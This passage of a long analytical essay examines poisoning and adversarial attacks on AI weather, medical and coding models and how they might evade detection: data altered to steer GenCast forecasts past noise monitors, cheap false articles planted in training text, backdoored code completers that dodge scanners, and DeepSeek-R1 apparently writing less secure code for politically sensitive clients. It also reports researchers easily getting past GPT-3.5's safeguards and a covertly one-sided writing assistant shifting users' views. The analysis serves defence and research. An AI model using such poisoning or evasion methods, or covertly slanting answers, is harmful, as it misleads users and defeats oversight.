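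A weather service might accept more false alarms. Suppose the test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% when it caught 3% of the attacks on wind forecasts, and that those attacks were all equally large. At a 5% rate, or about 37 false alarms a year, it would catch roughly a third of them. It would still catch only about 8% of attacks on rain forecasts.

The size of the added noise is also unclear. Imgrund and colleagues describe the limit both as the size of the added noise and as the increase in total noise, which are very different quantities. Because the variances of independent noise add, widening the total spread by 0.08% takes added noise about 4% as large as the normal spread. Only the second reading, an increase in total noise, seems to fit the table. If the limit were the size of the added noise itself, the added variance would be far below the random variation in a sample of five million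 values, and the test could hardly have caught DP-Attacker on temperature 46% of the time.

The test also measures only the amount of noise, not its pattern. An attacker's changes have a pattern, since they all push one forecast in one direction. They may also violate physical relationships, such as the one between pressure and wind, because the attack does nothing to preserve them. Imgrund and colleagues mention these violations as a possible way to detect the attack, but note that unaltered measurements don't fit the relationships perfectly either.

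In practice, a defender would do worse than the test in one important respect. Nobody knows the normal noise level to within a fraction of a percent, and that level drifts over time, which can hide an increase this small.

### What a real attacker would need

The attack requires full knowledge of the model, which is easy to get at present because the developers of most leading AI weather models publish them. An attacker without that knowledge could use trial and error, but the model accepts new data only every 12 hours. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 attempts, a low number for this kind of attack, would take 500 days. The attacker could instead build an imitation of the model from its published forecasts, but that would also be slow.

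A more serious gap is that the team altered the finished grid. A real attacker would control one satellite's readings, which are checked for quality and merged with readings from other sources before they reach the grid. The team's cautious noise limit is meant to allow for this, but it restricts only the total amount of change. The attack also needs a particular pattern across millions of values, and nobody has shown that one satellite's readings could produce it. The attack may become easier if forecasters adopt AI models that work directly from raw observations, which researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) are developing, because an attacker could then calculate the best change to each reading.

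The attacker also has to prepare the changes before the grid exists. Imgrund and colleagues suggest basing them on a forecast of the grid, but they report no experiment that does so. Forecasters issue a new forecast every time new data arrive, and one false forecast among several correct ones would look odd, so the attacker has to keep altering the data until people have acted on the false forecasts. Each new grid gives a monitor another chance to notice the changes. But each grid also builds on the previous one, so an attacker might achieve the same result with even smaller changes spread over several days.

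*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 intrusion into the systems of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, that disrupted satellite data for forecasting. It also shows how an attacker could choose a cyclone's forecast path without knowing much meteorology. Forecasters often use separate software to find cyclones in a forecast and draw their tracks. Deng and colleagues trained an imitation of that software, then used it to calculate which changes would produce the track they wanted, with penalties for giveaways such as zigzags. In their example, an attacker bends the forecast path of Hurricane Maria towards a region full of oil refineries and profits from the disturbance in the energy market.

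People who want to profit from the weather may have easier options than the GenCast attack. On 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose higher than anywhere else in Paris, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An anonymous user of the betting site Polymarket, who had bet on a high of 22°C, collected $21,398. Meteorologists concluded that the rise was not natural, and French authorities began investigating whether someone had tampered with the instrument. A tamperer would have needed no knowledge of AI. Because the bet depended on one reading at one station, a crude change to that reading would have been enough, even if it was noticeable. The GenCast attack suits a different kind of attacker, such as a state that needs people to believe a false forecast for days.

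In a white paper for ECMWF, *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) stress that such an attack would take a lot of effort. They know of none outside research and refer to the method's "claimed" ability to get past monitoring. They still take the possibility seriously, partly because people who distrust a forecast may ignore its warnings.

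### Comparing the forecast with a physics-based one

Before AI models, forecasters relied on programs that calculate the weather from the equations of physics, and many still run them. Imgrund and colleagues consider running a physics-based model as a check whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather, but reject this defence as inadequate for two reasons. It would miss an attack that hides a storm, because a forecast of calm weather would never trigger the check. And if the two models disagreed about a storm, that wouldn't prove an attack or a mistake, since AI models have predicted some extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

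The first objection applies only if forecasters run the physics-based model selectively. According to *Data driven climate modelling*, ECMWF runs its AI model alongside its older forecasting tools. ECMWF's director-general, Florence Rabier, says in the centre's *Unlocking the black box* that the AI model is especially useful in combination with physics-based systems. Where both models run every day, forecasters can compare all their forecasts, and the comparison will reveal a storm that only one model predicts, whichever model that is.

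The second objection is too strict, because a monitor only has to give someone a reason to investigate. The practical problem is how often the two models disagree for innocent reasons. Brocker et al. (2026) write that researchers are only beginning to understand where and when AI forecasts are useful, so forecasters don't yet have a good idea of what normal disagreement looks like.

Mother Jones' *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026) describes an April study in *Science Advances* that found AI models predict record-breaking weather poorly. They learn from past weather and tend to predict something closer to it, a problem physics-based models don't have. If the AI model misses a record storm that the physics-based model predicts, forecasters may well blame this known weakness and not suspect an attack. But they would also have good reason to trust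 the physics-based forecast and warn people anyway, so the attack would fail undetected.

All of this assumes that the altered data would not also fool the physics-based model. A second copy of GenCast would not help, because it would turn the same altered grid into much the same false forecast. A physics-based model also starts from the altered data, but the attacker tuned the changes to GenCast. Mahendran and colleagues argue that finding changes to steer a physics-based model would take too much time and money to be feasible. They give no figures, and their white paper also describes a tool that physics-based forecasters have long used to trace how small changes in the input affect the result. Imgrund and colleagues do not report testing their altered grids on a physics-based model. Such a test would show directly how much protection the comparison offers.

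Mahendran and colleagues also suggest combining several different models, because there may be no change that fools all of them and is still small enough to pass as noise. They are more sceptical of training a model on altered data so that it learns to ignore small changes. A small change in real weather sometimes decides whether a storm forms, so a model trained to ignore it would make worse forecasts. They mainly advise protecting the data before they reach the model, through secure transmission, controlled access and checks on whether readings are physically plausible. ECMWF plans to draw on this and related white papers in guidance for developers and in training.

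Imgrund and colleagues recommended delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless forecasters can fully trust their data sources. But weather services are already using such models. NOAA launched its own global AI models in late 2025, and ECMWF uses its own daily.

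## Medical models trained on planted errors

An attacker who falsifies weather data has to keep altering the readings for the attack to last, but one who poisons a model's training data only has to do so once, and the model repeats the error until its owner retrains it. Researchers have repeatedly tested such poisoning on medical models, whose wrong answers can injure patients who can't tell that they are wrong.

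### A dosage model with large errors

The drug-dosage example that Taddeo and colleagues gave in 2019 comes from real experiments. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues poisoned models that predict how much warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, a patient needs each week. The models used linear regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient, such as a gene variant or another medicine, by a weight and adds up the results. Training picks the weights that give the smallest average squared error on past patients.

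The team added false patient records to the training data. They adjusted these records in small steps, retraining the model as they went, to maximize its error on genuine patients. When false records made up 8% of the data, the recommended dose changed by about 75% for half the patients. At 20%, the dose recommended by one common type of regression changed by about 139% for half of them and by 359% for a tenth.

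These errors are too large to count as minimal divergences. The median patient in the data needed 30 mg a week, and a 75% increase would make that 52.5 mg. One such prescription might pass, since the clean model recommended at least that much for one patient in ten. But a hospital would notice if half its patients' doses changed this much, and doctors would soon see from clotting tests that the doses were wrong. The attack also maximised the error on genuine patients, which an owner measures with a validation set.

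Jagielski and colleagues also describe a less noticeable kind of poisoning, which changes the predictions for a few chosen patients and leaves the rest alone, but they did not test it. Their defence, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model and drops the records that fit worst, which brought the error to within 1% of the clean model's. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) reports success with another defence on 26 datasets. The warfarin result is now mainly of historical interest, because language models have given attackers a better way to hide medical errors.

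### False articles in the training text

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted errors in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Most of the Pile's medical content comes from PubMed, a US government database of research papers, but a significant part comes from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages whose medical claims nobody checks for accuracy.

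According to TechSpot, the team chose 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They poisoned some topics and left others as controls. They used GPT-3.5 to write the false articles in the style of research papers. The articles recommended treatments that don't work, for example, or played down side effects. The team easily got past the model's safeguards, and 50,000 articles cost them less than $100.

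They then trained six models of 1.3 billion parameters with false articles making up 0.5% or 1% of the training text, and a clean model for comparison. Later they trained models of four billion parameters, some with a much smaller share of false articles. They attacked only models they had trained themselves, which were far smaller than GPT-4 and Llama 2, although NYU Langone, the hospital system where they work, describes the attack as putting misinformation into those two models.

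The researchers measured the harm by giving each model the opening words of a sentence about a medical topic, its risks or its treatment, and letting the model continue. Reviewers read hundreds of these passages from poisoned and clean models and judged whether each could harm a patient.

### How much the answers changed

The smallest share of false training text that had a detectable effect was 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the team as saying that they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) with false text about vaccines, and that harmful content increased by 4.8%. The replacement took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

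That 4.8% rise was almost certainly in percentage points rather than relative to the clean model's rate. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose. If both figures describe the same test, a relative rise would mean a change from about 6.8% to 7.1%. Reviewers would have had to read tens of thousands of passages to tell that from chance, but they read hundreds. A rise in percentage points would mean a change from perhaps 2.4% to 7.2%, so the poisoned model would have given harmful answers about three times as often as the clean one.

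The evidence for this dose is weak. Carew, in a summary for physicians, gives a P value of 0.038, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 26 tries. The team lowered the dose step by step to find where the effect disappeared, so a borderline result is unsurprising, and the true limit could be somewhat higher or lower. Carew also points out that the study used only one training dataset. The results at larger doses don't depend on this figure. TechSpot reports that at those doses the models produced more misinformation on the poisoned topics and more harmful text on other medical subjects.

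The deviation is rare and plausible. Reviewers found no harm in more than nine in ten answers about vaccines, and the others read like ordinary medical prose. Even the clean model produced some harmful passages, so a doctor who caught a bad answer would probably blame the model's known tendency to make things up.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical case with the same problem. A poisoned radiology system misses early lung cancers more often in some groups of patients. These groups already receive worse health care, so nobody suspects an attack until a review of patient records years later.

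An attacker who wants fewer people to get vaccinated doesn't need to control any single answer. If 10,000 people a day ask the poisoned model about vaccines, about 480 more of them get a harmful answer than if the model were unpoisoned. But poisoning is of very little use for harming one particular patient, who would most likely get a normal answer.

### Why the benchmarks showed nothing

Developers usually judge a medical model by its score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of exam questions. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team used. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* reports a similar result for models poisoned during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted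 false medical facts by editing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model did about as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

One reason is that a benchmark contains few questions on any one topic. MedQA, one of the five, has 1,273 English test questions from medical licensing exams. Suppose ten of them concern vaccines and a clean model gets five of those right. Even if the poisoned model gets all ten wrong, its score drops by only five questions, or 0.4 percentage points. Two clean models can easily differ by more than that. If exactly one of them is right on each of 200 questions, and each model is equally likely to be right on any of those, their totals will typically differ by about 14 questions (the square root of 200).

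The other reason is that the benchmarks are multiple-choice. Alber and colleagues counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Suppose a clean model gives the correct option a probability of 50% and a false one 10%, and poisoning changes these to 40% and 25%. The correct option is still the most probable, so the score stays the same. But if the model made each claim at these rates when writing freely, the false one would appear in 25% of its answers instead of 10%. A question also can't detect a planted claim that isn't among its options.

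The models' small size may also have helped to hide the damage. Models this small probably score little better than guesswork on medical exams, so their scores could not fall much. The unchanged scores are therefore weak evidence that a large model would also keep its scores, though ten questions out of 1,273 can change the score of a model of any size by less than one percentage point.

A defender needs far fewer answers if he tests the topic the attack targets. If the share of harmful answers about vaccines rises from 2.4% to 7.2%, a defender who grades about 350 answers on vaccines will detect the rise nine times out of ten, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If one question in a hundred concerns vaccines and he grades random answers on all subjects together, the overall share of harmful answers rises by only 0.048 percentage points, and he needs about 1.9 million answers to detect the rise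 as reliably.

The defender usually doesn't know which topic to test. MedMCQA, another of the five benchmarks, draws on a collection of exam questions that covers more than 2,000 health care topics. Checking 350 answers per topic would mean grading 700,000 answers, and would produce about two false alarms even if nothing were wrong. Doctors could not grade that many, but a computer could if it had something to check the answers against.

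### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Removing the false articles before training would be better still, but *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of the field, calls expert screening of so much text impractical and prohibitively expensive. Alber and colleagues also tried three ways to repair the models after training, but none significantly reduced the harm. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied a relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuned one model on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

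This doesn't show that the remedies are useless. The models weren't trained to follow instructions, so asking them to be careful could hardly have helped. The search for relevant abstracts returned only nine different ones. When only about 7% of answers are harmful to begin with, a substantial improvement can fail to show up in a small sample.

The team's preferred defence checks what the model has written against a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts in the form of two concepts and a relationship, such as a drug, "may treat" and a disease. Theirs held 416,302 such facts about 21,706 concepts, which a program had extracted from PubMed. The check works in three steps:

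1. GPT-4 breaks the answer into statements of the same form.
2. A smaller language model matches each statement to the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" finds "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for that combination in the graph and flags the statement as potentially harmful if it isn't there.

"Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" is true, but the matching step tends to ignore the "not", so the program detects negation separately and reverses the verdict.

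The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The second figure depends on the proportion of test passages that were harmful. The team also reports that 78.1% of all verdicts were correct. Together, the three figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

A working model gives far fewer harmful answers than that. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 answers about vaccines, 72 of which are harmful.

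| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 66 | 524 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 404 |

Only about one flagged answer in nine would be harmful. A medical chatbot that withheld more than half of its good answers would be unusable. The check did better when people, rather than GPT-4, picked out the statements. The same calculation then gives a false-alarm rate of about 22%, though apparently on a different mix of passages.

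The check could still be used to monitor averages. When the share of harmful answers about vaccines rises from 2.4% to 7.2%, the share of flagged answers rises from about 57.3% to 59.0%. A monitor could detect that rise from about 16,000 answers on the topic, which a computer can check without human help. But the normal share of flagged answers would have to stay stable to within a fraction of a percentage point, and a change in what people ask about vaccines could move it further than that.

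Many of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, since the check flags any true statement that the graph lacks. The team also tried the UMLS Metathesaurus, a large vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health. It contained no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it, and captured only about 11% of true, harmless relationships. The check will also flag true statements about new treatments until someone adds them to the graph.

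Even a complete graph would miss some errors. A fact such as "drug, may treat, disease" doesn't include a dose, so an answer that names the right drug and ten times the right amount could pass. An answer that leaves out a warning could also pass, because every statement in it is true. An attacker who knows about the check would prefer errors like these. The graph still has a great advantage over a second copy of the model, because it comes from PubMed alone and poisoned web pages can't change it. It will, however, contain any errors that are in the research papers.

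### How many documents an attacker needs

TechSpot quotes the team's estimate that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the poison must make up the same share of the training data whatever the model's size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption does not hold for simple backdoors. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

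They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave most of the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Backdoored models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, about a sixth of the share that Alber and colleagues used.

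The first person to trigger the backdoor would notice the gibberish. The experiment shows that poisoning can take little effort, but it is no evidence that a subtle error would go unnoticed. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

The constant number may also not apply to false medical facts. A trigger phrase is so unusual that it doesn't appear in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to weaken the backdoor. But a larger collection of web text contains more true statements about vaccines, which can counteract the planted ones. An attacker might need more false articles for a larger model, as Alber and colleagues assumed, and rare topics would be easier targets than common ones.

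Later studies disagree about whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that the share matters more, because 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. But the result would be the same if 2,000 poisoned examples were already more than enough. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect, which would be hard to explain if only the share mattered. Both studies poisoned fine-tuning data, where the poisoned share is usually far higher than in web text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes during training.

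More complicated behaviour seems to need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant harmful behaviour in models that act as agents, carrying out tasks as well as answering questions. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded after post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts in about 20% of test cases. The models were small, and the team trained each low-dose version only once. But Souly and colleagues had not tested whether backdoors planted in the original training text survive realistic post-training. They did put a backdoor into a commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo, but by fine-tuning the finished model on poisoned examples through OpenAI's public service.

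An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who post their text in public comment sections. The researchers developed a way to estimate how much of this text would remain after developers crawled and filtered the web pages, and concluded that such an attack is feasible. An attacker would have to post more to make up for any text lost in that process. The $5 that Alber and colleagues paid covers only the writing, and a large posting campaign might attract attention long before anyone trained a model on the text.

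There are easier ways than poisoning training data to make a medical model repeat a falsehood. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how models respond to false claims in text that users give them. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* quotes one of the researchers as saying that a made-up recommendation in a hospital discharge note "can be repeated as if it were standard care". Someone who can alter a patient's notes can therefore mislead the model about that patient. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to mislead everyone who asks about a subject and can wait until the next model is trained.

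## Coding assistants that write slightly less secure code

Unlike a false medical claim, which does no harm until someone believes it, a flaw in a program can do harm without anyone reading the code, because the program runs with the flaw in it. An intruder may need only one vulnerability, which is a flaw that can be exploited. Programmers usually check new code with functional tests, which give the program inputs and check that it does its job. Most vulnerabilities don't affect the results of these tests. For example, a login page with a security hole still logs people in.

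*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that 29.2% of the correctly working programs written by four openly available models failed a security check. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) attributes such flaws to the public code models learn from, which contains many insecure examples. An attacker's flaws would therefore be mixed in with many accidental ones. Developers may not notice either kind. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that they have trouble spotting security problems and can trust generated code without good reason. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026.

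### Planted suggestions

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that poisoning can make a coding assistant recommend insecure code. The researchers attacked two autocompleters, tools that suggest how to finish the line a programmer is typing. One of them used GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers trained the tools to suggest well-known mistakes, such as an outdated protocol for secure connections and an encryption setting called ECB. ECB encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption, which reveals something about the content. A program that uses ECB still encrypts and decrypts correctly, and passes its functional tests.

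Before the attack, the GPT-2 tool never ranked ECB first among its suggestions. Afterwards it did so every time a programmer had to choose an encryption setting. A targeted version ranked ECB first 73% of the time in one chosen software project and almost never in others. These figures are for an attacker who can retrain the finished model. The team also tested a weaker attacker, who can only add files to the public code the model is trained on.

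In three case studies of targeted attacks, the tool's accuracy on ordinary suggestions fell from 92.6% to between 91.1% and 91.6%. Outside the targeted projects, its average confidence in ECB fell from 5.4% to 0.2%, so anyone who checked the poisoned tool for this mistake there would have found it safer than the clean one.

Schuster and colleagues found existing defences against poisoning largely ineffective. Their paper also accidentally shows how easily people overlook security mistakes. Two of the three real programs in the case studies misused encryption before any attack, and the team thank an anonymous reviewer for noticing this.

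Later attacks aimed to get past specific checks. To evade searches of the training data for insecure code, *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) left part of that code out of every planted file and still taught the model to write all of it. CodeBreaker, the attack in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), was designed to evade scans of the assistant's suggestions. It used GPT-4 to disguise the flaws, which then escaped both conventional scanners and language models looking for vulnerabilities. Current models may well catch flaws that the 2024 models missed.

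In all these experiments, the researchers knew which flaw they had planted and when it should appear, unlike someone who tests another company's model.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive phrases

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The US security company CrowdStrike tested whether R1 wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, and described the experiment in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike sells protection against security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

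CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks, covering subjects such as databases and cryptography, and combined each with 121 versions of a general instruction to R1. The plain version described R1 as a helpful assistant that generates code, and the others added who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan. None of these additions was relevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, or 250 per version of the instruction. It ran the model itself so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers.

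Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person independently scored 85 answers to check this judge, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between two versions rather than create one. But if the word "Tibet" in a program affected the judge's scores, it could create a difference, and CrowdStrike does not report hiding such words from the judge.

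R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when given the plain instruction, and in 27.2% when the instruction said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

That comparison changes both the type of system and the place. The Washington Post had reported some of CrowdStrike's results two months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats the Post's figures, including one for industrial control systems with no place or group named.

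| Who the code was for | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| Nobody named | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| An industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% |

If all four figures come from the same experiment, the industrial control system accounts for almost half of the reported increase. Adding Tibet accounts for the remaining 4.4 percentage points, or 11 programs out of 250. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

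Uren (2025) suspected in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that CrowdStrike had picked out particularly bad results. The highest of many results is usually high partly by luck. Even if no phrase had any effect, the rates for the 120 altered instructions would typically vary by about 2.5 points around 19%, and the highest would be around 25%. The Islamic State figure is much harder to explain by chance, although R1 refused 61% of requests for that group and may have written only about 100 programs for it.

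CrowdStrike probably has better evidence than the figure it published. Its lists of phrases yield 121 versions if it combined each of twelve general descriptions with each of nine places or groups (both counts include "none") and used thirteen named organisations on their own. Tibet would then appear in 3,000 prompts, enough to detect a rise of about three points. The company says that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. But it gives no averages for them, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect.

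In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application had a sign-up form, a welcome page and an admin panel for managing users, and it all appeared to work. But R1 had left out the code that checks who a visitor is, so anyone could open the admin panel. A programmer who only logged in and clicked around would have missed this, but opening the admin panel's address without logging in would have revealed it within a minute. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every application had severe flaws, whereas websites for a football fan club had milder ones.

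### How many programs it takes to see the gap

Suppose a company suspects that the Tibet phrase makes its coding assistant less secure, and that CrowdStrike's two rates are exactly right. It generates n programs with the phrase and n without, and compares the shares that are vulnerable. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410.

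As in the earlier formula for a shifted average, the first two numbers set the false-alarm rate and the chance of detection. The middle terms measure how much the two shares vary by chance. With 250 programs per version, CrowdStrike had only about a 59% chance of detection. It would need about 1,500 programs in each group to separate the effect of Tibet from that of the industrial control system.

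This assumes the company already suspects the phrase. If it instead tests 120 candidate phrases, each at the 5% level, it can expect about six false alarms even when every phrase is harmless. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the company needs about 1,000 programs per phrase, or 121,000 in total including those for the plain instruction. A computer can generate and score that many, but someone still has to think of the right phrase. An ordinary user, who sees a few dozen programs and always gives the same description of the employer, has no chance of noticing.

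In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the LessWrong user gersonkroiz describes trying to repeat the finding by running two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. A language model graded the answers, and the phrases made no noticeable difference. But by the same arithmetic, a test with 100 programs per group had only about a 28% chance of detecting the gap CrowdStrike reported.

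The real chance was probably lower still, because this judge rated about 85% of programs vulnerable even without a phrase, which left little room for a phrase to raise the rate. A further test, which used 282 samples from a public dataset and a scanner that looks for known mistakes in code, also found no noticeable difference. If each phrase was tested on all 282 samples and the scanner found flaws at CrowdStrike's rates, that test would have detected the gap about 64% of the time.

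According to the post, its authors had no security background and CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. The failed replication is a reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the replication was too small to rule out an effect.

*What's in America's Code?*, a larger Booz Allen study from May 2026, examined a similar question in newer models, comparing four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6, an American one. In one test, each model built an administration tool, either for an unspecified user or for a US government agency. With the agency named, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K2.5's score stayed level and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen also reports that standard security scanners missed many of the flaws.

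The reported comparison involves a different DeepSeek model and a different kind of phrase from CrowdStrike's, so it does not replicate CrowdStrike's result. The sample is also small. Booz Allen scored 1,016 answers across five models and 27 versions of the instruction, fewer than eight on average for each pairing of model and version. The firm sells AI evaluation services and government technology work, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes, and it wants Washington to block Chinese models from government use.

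### Attack, side effect or chance

CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to determine the cause of its result, and that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its models specifically to produce insecure code. Some readers nevertheless took the result as evidence of intent, including US congressman Darin LaHood, who said that it showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security.

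The company guesses that the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject changes its behaviour on others. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A model trained to comply may associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with bad things in general, and then write worse code when the prompt mentions them. R1 does treat these subjects differently, since it refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

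There are other innocent explanations. The Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* suggests that the code from regions such as Tibet in R1's training data may be lower quality. A commenter there suggests that any irrelevant detail might distract the model from its task, which would be easy to test with equally irrelevant but politically harmless phrases.

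Both explanations predict the measured gap, so it cannot show which is correct. If a side effect and a plot are equally likely to produce a gap of this size, someone who thought a side effect ten times as likely as a plot before the test should still think so afterwards. Only evidence that is more probable under one explanation than the other can change those odds.

Some details suggest that R1's flaws were a side effect rather than deliberate. The poisoned autocompleter repeatedly suggested one chosen flaw, which an attacker could then look for in finished programs. R1's flaws varied, and the code in one of CrowdStrike's examples was invalid and would not have run, so an intruder could not have exploited it. Islamic State had the worst rate in the table, as one would expect if the model writes worse code for groups it has learned to treat as bad. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 wrote its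 most secure code for American clients, which would be odd if the aim was to weaken the United States.

The possible gain to an attacker is also modest, because an intruder willing to search for vulnerabilities would hardly need the extra ones. If an organisation in Tibet runs ten programs that R1 wrote for it, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is already 88% at the 19% rate, and it rises to 96% at the 27.2% rate.

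None of this rules out an attack. A careful attacker would vary the flaws and keep the increase small, so that it looked like a side effect. Anyone who noticed the increase could then explain it innocently, much as the engineers whom fast16 targeted may have blamed their software version. Proof would have to come from outside the model's answers, such as from records of its training or planted files in the training data, and no such proof is public. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that nobody has produced solid evidence of hidden backdoors in Chinese models, and Booz Allen found none in its tests.

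A programmer can fix a flaw without knowing why the model wrote it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* notes that language models can find vulnerabilities in their own code and in other models' code. A second model could therefore review every program before anyone uses it. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports that giving the coding model more security information made its code more secure but less likely to work.

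The cause of the insecure code matters more when a company is deciding whether to keep using the model. Uren concludes that DeepSeek's users should be fine if they don't mention Tibet or other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. That is reasonable advice if the insecure code is a side effect of political training. If somebody planted it, the model may also write insecure code in response to non-political phrases that nobody has thought to test.

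## Assistants that lean towards a product or an opinion

A skilled reviewer can find the flaw in an insecure program by examining that program alone, but a biased recommendation may have no flaw to find. Suppose two running watches are equally good, and an assistant recommends the first in 53 of every 100 answers. Each answer is reasonable and would pass any of the four standards of correctness, but the first watch's manufacturer gets more customers than it would from an even split. The only thing that could be wrong is the proportion, and no single customer can see it.

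### Writing with a one-sided assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others wrote with an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

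People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. In that case, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, rather than to the 57% that multiplying the percentage by 2.04 would give.

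The assistant also affected what people later said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by about as much in the opposite direction. Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. People wrote 63% of their sentences without help from the model, and the posts of those who spent four to six minutes writing still shifted about half as much as the posts of those who rushed.

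Few people noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of participants who shared the assistant's view and 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. The division into these groups is approximate because the team asked for people's original opinions only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced them a little.

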